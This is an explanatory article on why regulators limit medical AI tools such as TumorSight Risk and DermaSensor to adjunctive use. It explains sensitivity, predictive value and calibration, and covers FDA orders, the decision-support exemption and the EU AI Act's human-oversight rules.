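# Medical AI as an adjunct: why its use is restricted and how clinicians and patients weigh its percentages

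## What does it mean to use an AI result as an adjunct?

Medical AI tools analyse a patient's scans, tissue slides, test results or records and return a finding, for example that a mammogram looks suspicious or that a cancer has a certain chance of coming back. Regulators allow companies to sell many of these tools only as adjuncts, which means that a clinician uses the result as one input to a decision and never as the sole basis for it. In standalone use, also called autonomous use, the result serves as the diagnosis or decision without a clinician's own assessment. Which of the two applies depends on the tool's intended use, which is the purpose, user and patient group that the regulator has authorised and the labelling states.

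A recent example is TumorSight Risk, software for breast cancer. In October, the Chicago company SimBioSys (2026) announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared it through the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The software is for women with early-stage breast cancer (stages I to IIIA) whose tumours respond to hormones and lack an excess of the growth protein HER2, a type that makes up about three quarters of US cases. It combines a breast MRI scan the patient has already had with pathology and clinical data. A product page from before the clearance, SimBioSys' *TumorSight Risk*, lists receptor status, tissue type, stage, grade, age and race among the inputs. The software produces a score from 0 to 100 and a category of low, intermediate or high risk. The company says doctors should consider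 this result alongside other relevant clinicopathologic factors, meaning the clinical facts and laboratory findings about the tumour.

To validate the software, researchers fixed the main analysis in advance and ran the software on the records of 2,129 past patients from the Mayo Clinic, Emory, Stanford and a hospital in Cedar Rapids. SimBioSys estimates the risk of recurrence among patients who scored 0 to 10 at 2.2% within five years and 6.2% within ten. Among those who scored 58 to 100, the estimates are 13.6% and 34.2%.

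A patient with a score of 58 therefore belongs to a group in which about 14 in 100 have a recurrence within five years, so her score does not mean a 58% risk. Her own risk is probably lower than 14%, because risk rises with the score and hers is at the bottom of the group's range, which runs up to 100. Each additional 10 points was associated with a 22% increase in relative risk, so a patient at 60 has about 1.8 times the risk of a patient at 30 (1.22 × 1.22 × 1.22), not twice the risk.

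The risk category also needs careful interpretation. OncLive's *FDA Clears TumorSight Risk, an MRI-Derived AI Recurrence Tool* (2026) reports five-year recurrence-free survival of 95.5% in the low-risk group and 89.6% in the high-risk group, so almost nine in ten "high-risk" women had no recurrence in that time. By ten years the gap had widened, with figures of 88.9% and 69.6%. The 69.6% estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 59.1% to 77.9%) because only 167 high-risk patients entered the analysis of years five to ten. ABC News' *New FDA-cleared AI tool could help predict if breast cancer will return* (2026) reported the company's figure that high-risk women had more than three times the risk of the low-risk group. The absolute difference at five years was about six percentage points.

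The published accounts do not quite agree. OncLive reports 2,138 patients and a hazard ratio (the rate of recurrence in one group divided by the rate in the other) of 2.81, while SimBioSys reports 2,129 patients and a 3.3-fold difference. OncLive's figures split all the patients into low and high groups, but the cleared product also has an intermediate category, which might account for some of the gap. The ratio fell to 2.18 after adjustment for clinical factors, so part of what the score captures is already in the patient's chart. SimBioSys discloses that the Mayo Clinic, whose researcher presented the results, has a financial interest in the company. The newspaper Mint pointed out that an association between score and recurrence does not establish that women live longer or avoid unnecessary treatment when their doctors use the tool.

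### Adjunctive use at the bedside

SimBioSys suggests that the score may help a woman and her oncologist weigh chemotherapy, or decide whether to continue endocrine (hormone-blocking) therapy beyond five years. If her score is 60, an oncologist using it as an adjunct considers it alongside the state of her lymph nodes, the grade of the tumour, any gene-expression test result, her other illnesses and how much she minds the side effects. Another woman with the same score may reasonably get a different treatment. A hospital that gave chemotherapy to everyone above 58 and to no one below would be deciding on the score alone, even if the software were labelled as an adjunct.

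Whether a clinician uses an AI score as an adjunct depends on how they reach a decision. An oncologist who weighs it with all the other evidence is using it as an adjunct, even if they choose the treatment it favored. The chart may look identical to that of an oncologist who glanced at the score and wrote the prescription, which is not adjunct use.

Labels express the limit in different ways. ArteraAI Breast, a comparable tool that analyses microscope slides of the removed tumour, is meant to assist physicians "along with other clinicopathological factors", according to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. A warning adds that physicians should use it together with a complete standard-of-care evaluation. SimBioSys also sells TumorSight Viz, which measures tumours on MRI and draws them in three dimensions. Its indications, reproduced in Innolitics' *TumorSight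 Viz*, state that clinicians should not base decisions about a patient's care solely on its results. None of these labels specifies how much weight the result should get. The legal reasons for the limit vary with the type of device.

### Diagnosis, prognosis and the tool's place in the work

A diagnostic tool estimates whether a patient has a condition now, while a prognostic tool estimates what will happen to her later. This affects how soon anyone can discover an error. A biopsy can settle a diagnosis within days, but a ten-year forecast takes ten years to check, and treatment alters the outcome in the meantime.

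The FDA's device classes partly follow this distinction. In its clearance letter for Koios DS, FDA (2026) used the class "computer-assisted diagnostic software" for lesions suspicious of cancer. For MammoScreen, FDA (2026) used a class that covers both detecting and diagnosing lesions. TumorSight Risk and ArteraAI Breast are prognostic, since their patients already have a cancer diagnosis. Clairity Breast also makes predictions, but it uses an ordinary screening mammogram to estimate a woman's risk of developing breast cancer within five years (Applied Radiation Oncology, *FDA Clears First AI Tool to Predict 5-Year Breast Cancer Risk*, 2025).

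The same software can also have quite different roles in a clinic's routine. Suppose a screening centre runs an AI tool on its mammograms.

- **Triage.** The software sorts the queue so that a radiologist reads the most suspicious images first. She still reads all of them. If the centre let the lowest-ranked images go unread, the software would be making a standalone decision for those women.
- **Second reader.** The radiologist records her own opinion, then sees the software's result and may revise what she wrote.
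- **Concurrent aid.** The software's marks are on the screen from the start, while she reads.
- **Added risk estimate.** The software contributes a number that the radiologist could not have read off the image herself, such as a five-year risk. She has no finding of her own to set against it, only other risk factors.
- **Standalone decision.** The software's result determines whether the centre calls the woman back, and no radiologist looks.

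Second-reader and concurrent use differ in when the radiologist sees the software's result. The timing matters because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, either by following wrong advice or by missing what the system did not flag. A radiologist who has already written down an opinion can at least compare it with the software's.

### What the clinician sees

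The simplest AI output is a yes/no flag. A category, such as low, intermediate or high, sorts patients a little more finely. A risk score ranks patients by risk and need not be a probability. A predicted probability is the model's estimate, from 0 to 100%, that a patient has a condition or will have an outcome within a stated time. Cut-offs can turn a probability into a category, but a clinician who sees only the category can't work out the original probability.

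An ArteraAI Breast report gives a score, a low or high category, and the five- and ten-year rates of distant metastasis (spread of the cancer to other parts of the body) that the company observed in its validation study. These percentages therefore describe what happened to earlier patients with comparable scores. In that study of 1,271 patients, 2.8% of the low-risk group and 16.6% of the high-risk group had a distant metastasis within ten years. For TumorSight Risk, the ten-year rate for the high-risk group is about 30%, but it covers recurrence of any kind. A doctor who sees only the word "high" on both reports could easily take it to mean the same thing.

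Cut-offs cause a further difficulty because a small change in score can move a sample into a different category. In a test described in the FDA's summary, three laboratories each scanned the same 50 samples on five different days. On one of the two scanner models, 47 samples stayed in one category throughout. But one sample with an average score of 30.4, close to the cut-off, came out low on 8 of its 15 scans and high on the other 7, although its score varied by only about 4%. One laboratory got "low" every time and another got "high" every time. A clinician has a chance of recognising such a borderline case only if she can see the score as well as the category.

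### How much a flag tells

The chance that a flagged patient is ill depends on both the tool and the group being tested. Suppose a tool tests 1,000 people, 50 of whom have the disease. The base rate, which is the share of the group with the disease, is 5%. Sensitivity is the share of ill people the tool flags, so a tool with 90% sensitivity flags 45 of the 50. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the tool doesn't flag. If its specificity is 80%, the tool leaves 760 of the other 950 people unflagged and wrongly flags 190.

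| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Not ill | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 235 | 765 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are ill. Here it is 45 out of 235, or 19%. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

With these numbers the calculation is 0.045 ÷ 0.235, or about 19%. Someone who knows that the tool has "90% sensitivity" may well think a flag means a 90% chance of disease, which is almost five times too high. The tool is still useful, because a flag raises the probability from 5% to 19%, which may justify a further test, and fewer than 1 in 100 of the 765 unflagged people are ill. But a clinic that treated on the flag alone would treat 190 healthy people along with 45 ill ones.

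Now move the same tool to a specialist clinic where 300 of every 1,000 patients have the disease. It flags 270 ill people and 140 healthy ones, and the positive predictive value rises to 66%. In a population with only 10 cases per 1,000, it flags 9 ill people and 198 healthy ones, and the value drops to 4%. (This assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one group to the next. In practice they can shift too, for instance when the specialist clinic sees more advanced and more obvious disease.)

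The same arithmetic gives a rough picture of TumorSight Risk's high-risk category, treated as a flag for recurrence within five years. From the group sizes and survival rates in OncLive's report, about 34 of the 323 high-risk patients and 82 of the 1,815 low-risk patients would have a recurrence in that period. That makes the sensitivity about 29%, the specificity about 86% and the positive predictive value about 10%. Most of the early recurrences would occur among women in the low-risk category because there are so many more of them, so a "low risk" result would be a poor reason for an oncologist to stop looking for recurrence.

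Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. Unlike the measures above, it does not require a cut-off. A common measure for prognostic tools is the C-index, which, according to the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), runs from 0.5 for a test no better than chance to 1 for a perfect one. Real values tend to fall well short of 1. In the research AACR describes, a model that combined tissue images with clinical and molecular data reached 0.705 for distant recurrence over 15 years, compared with 0.617 for the gene-expression test that had guided chemotherapy in the trial. A value of 0.705 means that in about seven of ten pairs of patients whose outcomes can be compared, the patient with the earlier recurrence had the higher predicted risk.

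A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 20 in 100 patients given a 20% risk have the outcome. A model can rank patients correctly by risk and still be poorly calibrated. For example, doubling every probability from a well-calibrated model, from 10% to 20% and from 30% to 60%, would keep the ranking the same but make every percentage wrong. The hazard ratio of 2.81 for TumorSight Risk is evidence of discrimination, the ability to separate higher-risk from lower-risk patients, but it doesn't show whether the percentages SimBioSys attaches to each range of scores will hold for new patients in other hospitals.

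## Why do regulators limit some AI tools to adjunctive use?

The FDA authorises a device for a particular use by particular people, based on the maker's evidence for that use. If a company tested its software only with doctors who also examined the patient, nobody knows how patients would fare without those doctors. This lack of evidence explains much of the adjunctive limit, but the agency also has other reasons, some stronger than others. The fullest recent account of them is the FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026), a final order of 25 March on devices that help doctors judge suspicious spots on the skin.

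### The 2026 order on skin-lesion devices

The order applies to two existing products. MelaFind, which the FDA approved in 2011, takes images of a mole or other skin lesion at several wavelengths of light. Nevisense, which it approved in 2017, measures the skin's electrical impedance. Both are for dermatologists who want more information before deciding whether to do a biopsy.

US law sorts medical devices into three classes. A new kind of device starts in class III, the strictest, and needs premarket approval. Its maker must fully describe how it makes the device, often undergo an inspection, and file annual reports after approval. A class II device usually needs only 510(k) clearance, which tends to be quicker, but its maker must meet special controls, the testing and labelling requirements the FDA sets for that type of device. MelaFind and Nevisense were both in class III, and in June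 2022 the FDA proposed moving them to class II.

At a meeting on 28 and 29 July 2022, most members of its advisory panel wanted more information about how the devices perform in real-world use, and several opposed the move altogether. Some thought that a false negative, a cancer that the device classes as harmless, could be very dangerous even if doctors used the result only as an adjunct.

The FDA went ahead nearly four years later. It argued that it had enough information from MelaFind's approval file, published studies (including the main trial of Nevisense) and its own databases of recalls and reported problems. It also gave weight to the adjunctive limit itself, since standalone use "would present greater risks". But it tightened the special controls in response to the panel. Since 24 April 2026, the maker of a device of this type has had to:

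- show that doctors characterise lesions more accurately with the device than without it
- show that the device's own output has at least 90% sensitivity for lesions with high metastatic potential (those likely to spread, such as melanoma), or give a clinical justification for a lower figure
- justify the device's specificity on clinical grounds
- test it on patients who represent the intended population in age, skin type and site of the lesion
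- carry out a human factors assessment, which checks that the intended users can operate the device safely
- collect further data once the device is on sale, unless the FDA decides that the earlier evidence is sufficient.

The maker must also state on the label that the device is not a standalone diagnostic, that doctors should not use it to confirm a diagnosis, and that it is intended for physicians trained in skin cancer.

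The FDA counts using a device beyond its adjunctive role as a use error, along with scanning the wrong part of the body or using incompatible equipment. The agency's examples of exceeding that role are "overreliance on the device output" and using the output alone to decide how to manage a patient. It warns that either may reduce accuracy.

### Who chose the lesions?

Regulators limit some AI tools to adjunctive use partly because the accuracy figures depend on a doctor having chosen what to scan. The FDA requires tests in which representative users, such as dermatologists, select the lesions. The maker must also justify the number and range of "mimics", benign lesions that look malignant. A sensitivity of 90% in such a test applies to lesions that a specialist already found suspicious.

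The FDA authorised a related device, DermaSensor, in January 2024 under a separate classification (FDA, 2024). It is for physicians who are not dermatologists and must decide whether to refer a patient to one. The doctor touches a probe to the lesion, and software analyses the scattered light. The device then displays either "Monitor" or "Investigate Further", the latter with a score from 1 to 10.

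Innolitics' *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc* (2024) reproduces the FDA's summary of the evidence. In the main trial, 30 primary care physicians at 22 sites in the United States and Australia picked out 1,579 suspicious lesions, all of which were biopsied. Of these, 224 (14%) were high-risk, meaning cancers or severely atypical moles. The device flagged 214 of the 224, a sensitivity of 95.5%. It also flagged 1,074 of the 1,355 benign lesions, so its specificity was only 20.7%. A flagged lesion therefore had a 17% chance of being high-risk, hardly more than the 14% before the scan. A "Monitor" result was more informative, since only 10 of those 291 lesions (3%) were high-risk.

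Now suppose a clinic scanned every mole on its patients' bodies, and 1 in 100 was malignant. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the device would flag about 80% of the moles, and a flagged mole would have a 1.2% chance of being malignant. Nobody knows whether they would, because the trial did not include moles that doctors thought harmless. Some commenters wanted the FDA's 2026 order to allow the devices to be used for screening and triage, but the agency replied that it would need more data.

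This reason is hard to dispute, but it justifies only part of the limit. It shows that a trained person should choose the lesions, but not whether that person must then weigh the device's result against other evidence. A company could, in principle, run a trial in which dermatologists chose the lesions and then followed the device's output exactly. If patients did well, the FDA would have evidence for a less restrictive label.

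### The doctor as a safeguard

The FDA also counts on the doctor to catch the device's mistakes. Because the device only adds information to a doctor's decision, the FDA believes its controls "effectively mitigate the potential negative consequences of an incorrect diagnosis". A device with 90% sensitivity misses 10 melanomas in every 100. If the dermatologist was already worried enough to biopsy 8 of those 10 whatever the device showed, only 2 are missed, but all 10 are missed if she skips the biopsies because of the device's negative results.

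Three studies of DermaSensor give some idea of how well this safeguard works. In one, 108 doctors looked at images of 50 lesions, half of them malignant, once with the device's output and once without. With it, they referred 91.4% of the malignant lesions, up from 82.0%. They also referred more of the harmless ones, so their specificity fell from 44.2% to 32.4%. That was still higher than the device's own 20.7% in the main trial, and the FDA concluded that doctors' judgement may partly make up for the device's false alarms.

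The doctors using the device missed 8.6% of the malignant lesions, while the device alone missed 4.5% in the main trial. The two sets of lesions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the doctors overruled some correct warnings along with the false ones.

In another of the studies, 77 doctors decided whether each lesion needed referral, saw the device's result and could then change their minds. They correctly switched from "do not refer" to "refer" 248 times and wrongly switched the other way 49 times. The FDA reasonably took this ratio of about five to one as evidence of an overall benefit. But the safeguard is supposed to work in cases like those 49, where a doctor was right to worry and dropped the referral after seeing the result.

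The doctors in these studies saw only images. With a real patient, they could feel the lesion and ask whether it had changed, which might make them harder to mislead. But they might also be tired or in a hurry.

### Does standalone use need higher accuracy?

The 2022 panel advised that a standalone device should meet higher thresholds for sensitivity and specificity than an adjunctive one. For DermaSensor, an adjunctive device, the FDA accepted a specificity of 20.7% because a missed cancer is far worse than a needless referral and because the result would be only one component of the doctor's decision. A practice that acted on the device alone would have referred 1,074 of the trial's 1,355 benign lesions. The trial's doctors, judging without it, had a specificity of 54.2%, which corresponds to about 620 such referrals.

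The device was slightly better than the doctors at telling malignant lesions from benign ones, with a discrimination score of 0.79 against their 0.74 (0.5 is chance). The doctors referred fewer harmless lesions mainly because they were less cautious, and they missed 17% of the high-risk ones. According to an estimate in Innolitics' copy of the summary, if they had been cautious enough to match the device's sensitivity, their specificity would have been 9.0%, less than half the device's. So the FDA can limit a tool to adjunctive use even when it distinguishes malignant from benign lesions better than its users do.

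A better argument against relying on DermaSensor alone is that its results vary from one scan to the next. Researchers had doctors scan 64 lesions repeatedly. Repeat scans agreed with a negative result ("Monitor") only 46% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 60%) and with a positive result 95% of the time. Scores from 1 to 8 matched on a repeat scan less than 37.5% of the time. A doctor who sends a patient home because of a single "Monitor" could well have got the opposite result by scanning again. The FDA judged this variability acceptable in light of the clinical results and had the company include it in the labelling.

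The adjunctive limit also makes a device easier to authorise. In the 2026 order, the FDA cites the limit to explain why it did not need more real-world data before reclassifying the devices and why makers need not report minor changes to them. A company therefore has a reason to accept the limit even if it expects many doctors to do whatever the device suggests.

### Can a label make anyone use a result adjunctively?

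Several commenters on the proposed order worried that people would use the devices as standalone diagnostics whatever the label said. This is a serious objection because the FDA's case depends heavily on adjunctive use. If a doctor simply follows the output, her patient faces the risks of standalone use with a device that only had to meet the standard for an adjunct. Experiments have shown that clinicians sometimes follow wrong advice from software.

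The FDA addresses this mainly through human factors testing, labelling and data collected after sale. Makers must explain on the label how to interpret each output and what can go wrong if a user misreads it. In DermaSensor's human factors test, 15 primary care physicians and 15 physician assistants and nurses practised on mock lesions and answered questions. All 30 knew that they should not use the device as the sole means of diagnosis. This is good evidence that the instructions were clear, though we can infer little from it about what the same people would do in a busy clinic.

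A label can go beyond a general warning and specify when doctors should give a device's result less weight. DermaSensor's main trial and its training data included few melanomas in people with darker skin. The trial had only 12 in patients with the three darkest of the six standard skin types, and the device detected 10 of them. The FDA therefore states in its summary that doctors should decide whether to refer such patients with suspicious pigmented lesions based primarily on clinical concern.

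Sara Gerke, a law professor, had called for more information of this kind in *“Nutrition Facts Labels” for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices* (2023). She argued that the United States had no labelling standards for AI devices and that many makers did not disclose the sex or race of the patients in their data. She imagines a Black woman whose dermatologist photographs her moles with a new AI tool instead of using his usual magnifying instrument. The tool, trained mostly on white skin, misses an early melanoma, and she goes home relieved. Under the 2026 order, makers of skin-lesion devices must describe the patients whose data they used to develop the algorithm and any groups for whom they have not validated it. These details would have helped Gerke's dermatologist only if he had read the label and then examined the mole himself.

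Requiring doctors to do better with the device than without it is a stronger protection than any warning. A study that tests this measures the effects of however the participants use the result, including following it blindly. If overreliance did more harm than the device did good, the doctors would be no more accurate with it. But such studies can differ from practice. For example, half the lesions in the 108-doctor study were malignant, compared with 14% in the main trial. The FDA accepts that users' accuracy may change over time or differ from what earlier studies found.

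This is why the FDA added the requirement for data after sale. It expects a maker to enrol the first patient within 6 months of agreeing a study plan, half the patients within 24 months and all of them within 36. Doctors could therefore use a device for more than three years before anyone knows how well they use it. The Hospitalist reported that the FDA also required further validation testing of DermaSensor after launch.

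### How the wording differs for prognostic tools

The FDA words the limit differently for tools that predict the course of a disease, and asks for different evidence. FDA (2025) authorised ArteraAI Prostate, which analyses biopsy images to estimate a man's ten-year risks of metastasis and of death from prostate cancer. ArteraAI Breast followed through the 510(k) route, in which the company compared it with the prostate tool. Innolitics' *DEN240047 · Clairity, Inc* (2025) reproduces the FDA's order for Clairity Breast, under the name Allix5.

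| Tool | Intended user | Wording of the limit | Evidence about clinicians using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MelaFind and Nevisense type (2026 order) | Physicians trained in skin cancer | "not intended for use as a standalone diagnostic" | Must show that users are more accurate with the device |
| DermaSensor | Physicians who are not dermatologists | Not "the sole diagnostic criterion" | Three studies of doctors with and without it |
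| Clairity Breast | Qualified healthcare professionals | Not "the sole determinant for clinical decision-making" | No such comparison among the special controls |
| ArteraAI Prostate and Breast | Physicians | "along with other clinicopathological factors" | No such comparison among the special controls |

The FDA requires evidence that the prognostic tools' predictions are sound. Clairity tested its software on 77,511 mammography exams from 44,112 patients and had to check calibration as well as discrimination. It did not have to show that doctors make better decisions when they see the percentage. This is probably because such a study would be slow and difficult, since forecasts take years to check.

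The doctor is also a weaker safeguard here, because an oncologist has no finding of her own to compare with a ten-year risk. She can still consider facts that the number leaves out. For instance, the 16.6% ten-year metastasis rate for ArteraAI Breast's high-risk group is an average, and the FDA reports 20.1% for white patients in that group and 6.4% for African American patients. The 6.4% figure is based on only 4 metastases among 63 patients, so it may be far off, but it is a reason to be cautious about applying the average to everyone in the group.

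The FDA lists overreliance among the risks of Clairity Breast. It also worries that a woman with a low result will think her risk is negligible and skip routine screening. It addresses these risks through labelling and a plan for monitoring the software in use, and Clairity must report the software's current performance to users. For ArteraAI Prostate, the risk it lists is "incorrect interpretation of test results by the user", and the label must carry the same standard-of-care warning as ArteraAI Breast's.

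### What evidence lifts the limit?

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system to give a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels that can cause blindness. If it finds more than mild disease, it advises referral to an eye specialist. Otherwise it advises another test in 12 months.

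The system's maker had tested it the way clinics would use it. Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Staff with no experience of eye imaging took the photographs after a short training course, and an independent reading centre provided the reference diagnoses. The system's sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5% the researchers had set in advance.

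That sensitivity is lower than the 90% that the FDA now asks of an adjunctive skin device, so standalone use does not always require a higher figure on every measure. Retinopathy usually develops slowly, so a missed case may still be caught in time at the next yearly test, while a missed melanoma can spread. Many people with diabetes also had no regular eye examination, so their alternative to the software was often no test at all. The FDA allows the system to screen patients without a clinician, but a specialist still examines everyone it refers, and clinicians remain involved in diagnosis and treatment.

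The Dexcom G5, a glucose sensor worn under the skin, went through the same change of status, though it is not an AI tool. At first, people with diabetes had to confirm its readings with a fingerstick blood test before choosing an insulin dose. In December 2016, the FDA allowed them to dose from the sensor alone, after reviewing two studies, with 130 adults and children in total, that compared its readings with blood glucose meters and laboratory tests over seven days. Users still needed two fingersticks a day to calibrate the sensor.

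Many users were already dosing from the sensor despite the label. The FDA's decision changed the label to match that practice and allowed Dexcom to teach people how to do it safely. When people ignore a limit, regulators can also lift it, provided the evidence supports what people are doing.

The ArteraAI and Clairity authorisations of 2025 and 2026 all kept the adjunctive limit. In March 2026 the FDA noted that it had not authorised any phone or web app for the public to assess their own lesions for skin cancer. By contrast, the British company Skin Analytics announced in 2025 that its skin-cancer software, DERM, had received European certification for autonomous use.

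## What do the rules ask of a clinician who uses a risk score?

Most rules on medical software apply to the companies that make it and the hospitals that use it. The FDA checks whether the software enables a doctor to think for herself before acting on a score, not whether she actually does. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. The doctor's own legal duty comes mainly from malpractice law, which lets a patient sue if the doctor's care fell below the standard of a competent colleague.

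### When US law exempts decision support software

The makers of the tools described so far needed the FDA's permission to sell them. Much other software that advises doctors needs none. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded software from the legal definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria, which the agency interprets in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

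1. The software is not meant to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
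4. It is meant to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them to make a decision about an individual patient.

TumorSight Risk, Clairity Breast and the ArteraAI tools all fail criterion 1 because they analyse images. The exemption matters for calculators that use facts already in the chart, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results.

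Criterion 4 sets a stricter standard than the adjunct labels do. A typical label warns doctors not to base a decision solely on a result. A surgeon who gave a little weight to other evidence would comply with that, even if she still relied primarily on the score. But criterion 4 concerns what the maker intends and discloses. If the software explains its basis properly and a hurried doctor copies the score into her plan without reading the explanation, the software stays exempt.

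The FDA recommends that makers meet criterion 4 by describing the intended users and patients, the inputs, how they developed and validated the algorithm, and anything missing from the individual patient's data. In one FDA example, a program uses the patient's record and the radiologist's report to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. The maker trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and the doctor has plenty of time to think. The program still fails the criterion because the doctor cannot find out which facts it took from the record, whether the validation data were independent of the training data, or which variables influenced its advice. A program that ranks chemotherapy drugs can meet the criterion if it gives the doctor the full reports of the clinical studies behind the ranking and shows which of those studies best match the patient.

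A machine-learning model is much harder to review in this way. A doctor can read a trial report and disagree with it, but if a model gives her patient a 23% risk, she can't work out whether that figure is right from a list of the most influential variables. The law firm Covington noted that the FDA's guidance does not directly address how AI products could meet the criteria, although the agency's commissioner had presented the guidance as a way to promote innovation.

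### Why the FDA stopped treating every risk score alike

In September 2022, the FDA held that software fails criterion 3 if it "identifies a risk probability or risk score for a specific disease or condition" (FDA, 2022). It reasoned that such software gives a specific output instead of supporting a recommendation. It also thought automation bias was more likely when software offers a single answer rather than a list of options. On this reading, almost any program that calculated a patient's risk of a named disease was a device.

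The FDA deleted that sentence when it revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 (reissued on 29 January with a minor correction). It still holds that software fails criterion 3 if it provides a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output, and it did not declare that risk scores meet the criterion. But it no longer intends to enforce the device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The FDA's examples of this policy, called enforcement discretion, include several risk scores.

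A score of this kind is therefore a device for which the FDA has chosen not to enforce its requirements. The slides in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, by the FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026), mark each such example as meeting every criterion except the third. Some legal commentary is less clear on this, such as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, which suggests that software with a single recommendation can now count as a non-device. The difference matters because the FDA can start enforcing its requirements for these devices whenever it sees a need, as the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*.

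The agency illustrates the new boundary with pairs of similar programs:

| Enforcement discretion | Still regulated | Why the FDA still regulates it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of future cardiovascular events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Fails criterion 4 |
| Risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, from clinical characteristics and published evidence | Risk of death during surgery or the hospital stay, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care | Fails criterion 4 |

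Whether the FDA regulates a score also depends on its inputs. The FDA would regulate the cardiovascular score if its maker added genetic variants with no established relevance, and the transplant score if its maker added medical images.

In both pairs the regulated program leaves the doctor little time. A doctor discussing a patient's long-term cardiovascular risk can repeat the blood pressure reading, check the smoking history and ask about the family. If software warns her that a patient may have a heart attack within 24 hours, she may have to act before she can review anything. The FDA does not specify where the line falls between 24 hours and several years, and Gonzalez and Newberger complain that developers cannot tell where it is.

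Keeping the urgent tools under review is sensible, but leaving others unreviewed could harm patients. If a score reported twice everyone's true ten-year risk, doctors could prescribe unnecessary drugs for years before anyone noticed. Clairity had to show the FDA that its five-year predictions were calibrated. The maker of a cardiovascular score under enforcement discretion should describe its validation to the doctor, but the FDA doesn't check the calibration before sale. Gonzalez and Newberger, who generally welcome lighter regulation, warn that risk scores could harm patients if their makers have not validated them properly.

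### Did the FDA drop automation bias?

The FDA moved its discussion of automation bias and time-critical decisions from criterion 3 to criterion 4 of its guidance. *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026), by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, reported instead that the agency had removed the discussion and so widened the range of software that could escape regulation. The 24-hour score remains regulated because the current guidance still defines automation bias and explains that urgency makes it worse.

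The FDA dropped one part of the argument, the claim that a single answer is more likely than a list to produce automation bias. It could hardly have kept this claim while relaxing its policy on single answers. But nothing in the guidance suggests that new evidence prompted the change. The only study the guidance cites on automation bias is a 2004 article published by the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and Cooley criticises it for relying on such an old source. Researchers have since measured the bias directly in clinicians.

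The relaxation does not extend to software that advises patients. Criterion 3 covers only recommendations to health professionals, so a program that gives the same cardiovascular risk to a patient is a device. The FDA may still choose not to enforce device requirements for some low-risk products under other policies. The distinction makes sense if the doctor is the safeguard, since a patient at home has no one to review the number with her.

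### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Under Article 14, whose current text is available on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers (roughly, the makers) of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
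- remain aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
- intervene in the system's operation or stop it.

Another provision, Article 26, requires deployers, such as hospitals, to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Overriding a risk score is technically easy because the doctor can choose another treatment. It is much harder to ensure that doctors stay aware of automation bias, or to verify that they do. A maker can put a warning on the screen, but an inspector can't easily tell whether a doctor still has it in mind at her fortieth patient of the day. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests are poorly suited to requirements like this one.

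The duty may also fall on the wrong party. According to *Automation bias in the AI Act*, the focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, the hospital controls how many scans each radiologist must read, not the company that sells it the software. The hospital's duty to provide "support" could cover workload, but Article 26 sets no workload limit.

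None of this binds medical devices yet. Most AI medical devices count as high-risk because an independent body must assess them before sale, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. The high-risk rules were due to apply to them from 2 August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed that date by a year. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that Article 14 will apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus's earlier date of 2 December 2027 is for separately listed uses such as recruitment and education.

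If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hospital could therefore have two similar risk scores in 2029, only one of which had to meet Article 14.

The date may change again. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the trade association MedTech Europe regretted that medical technology had not won an exemption from the Act's direct requirements. But in December 2025 the Commission proposed making the EU's device laws the main framework for medical devices and limiting how far the AI Act applies to them. If legislators adopt that proposal before August 2028, Article 14 may never apply to these devices in its present form.

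### When a score counts as the decision

European data protection law already applies to medical scores. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A risk score might fall under this article even when a doctor makes the final decision. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score can fall under it even when a lender decides whether to grant the loan.

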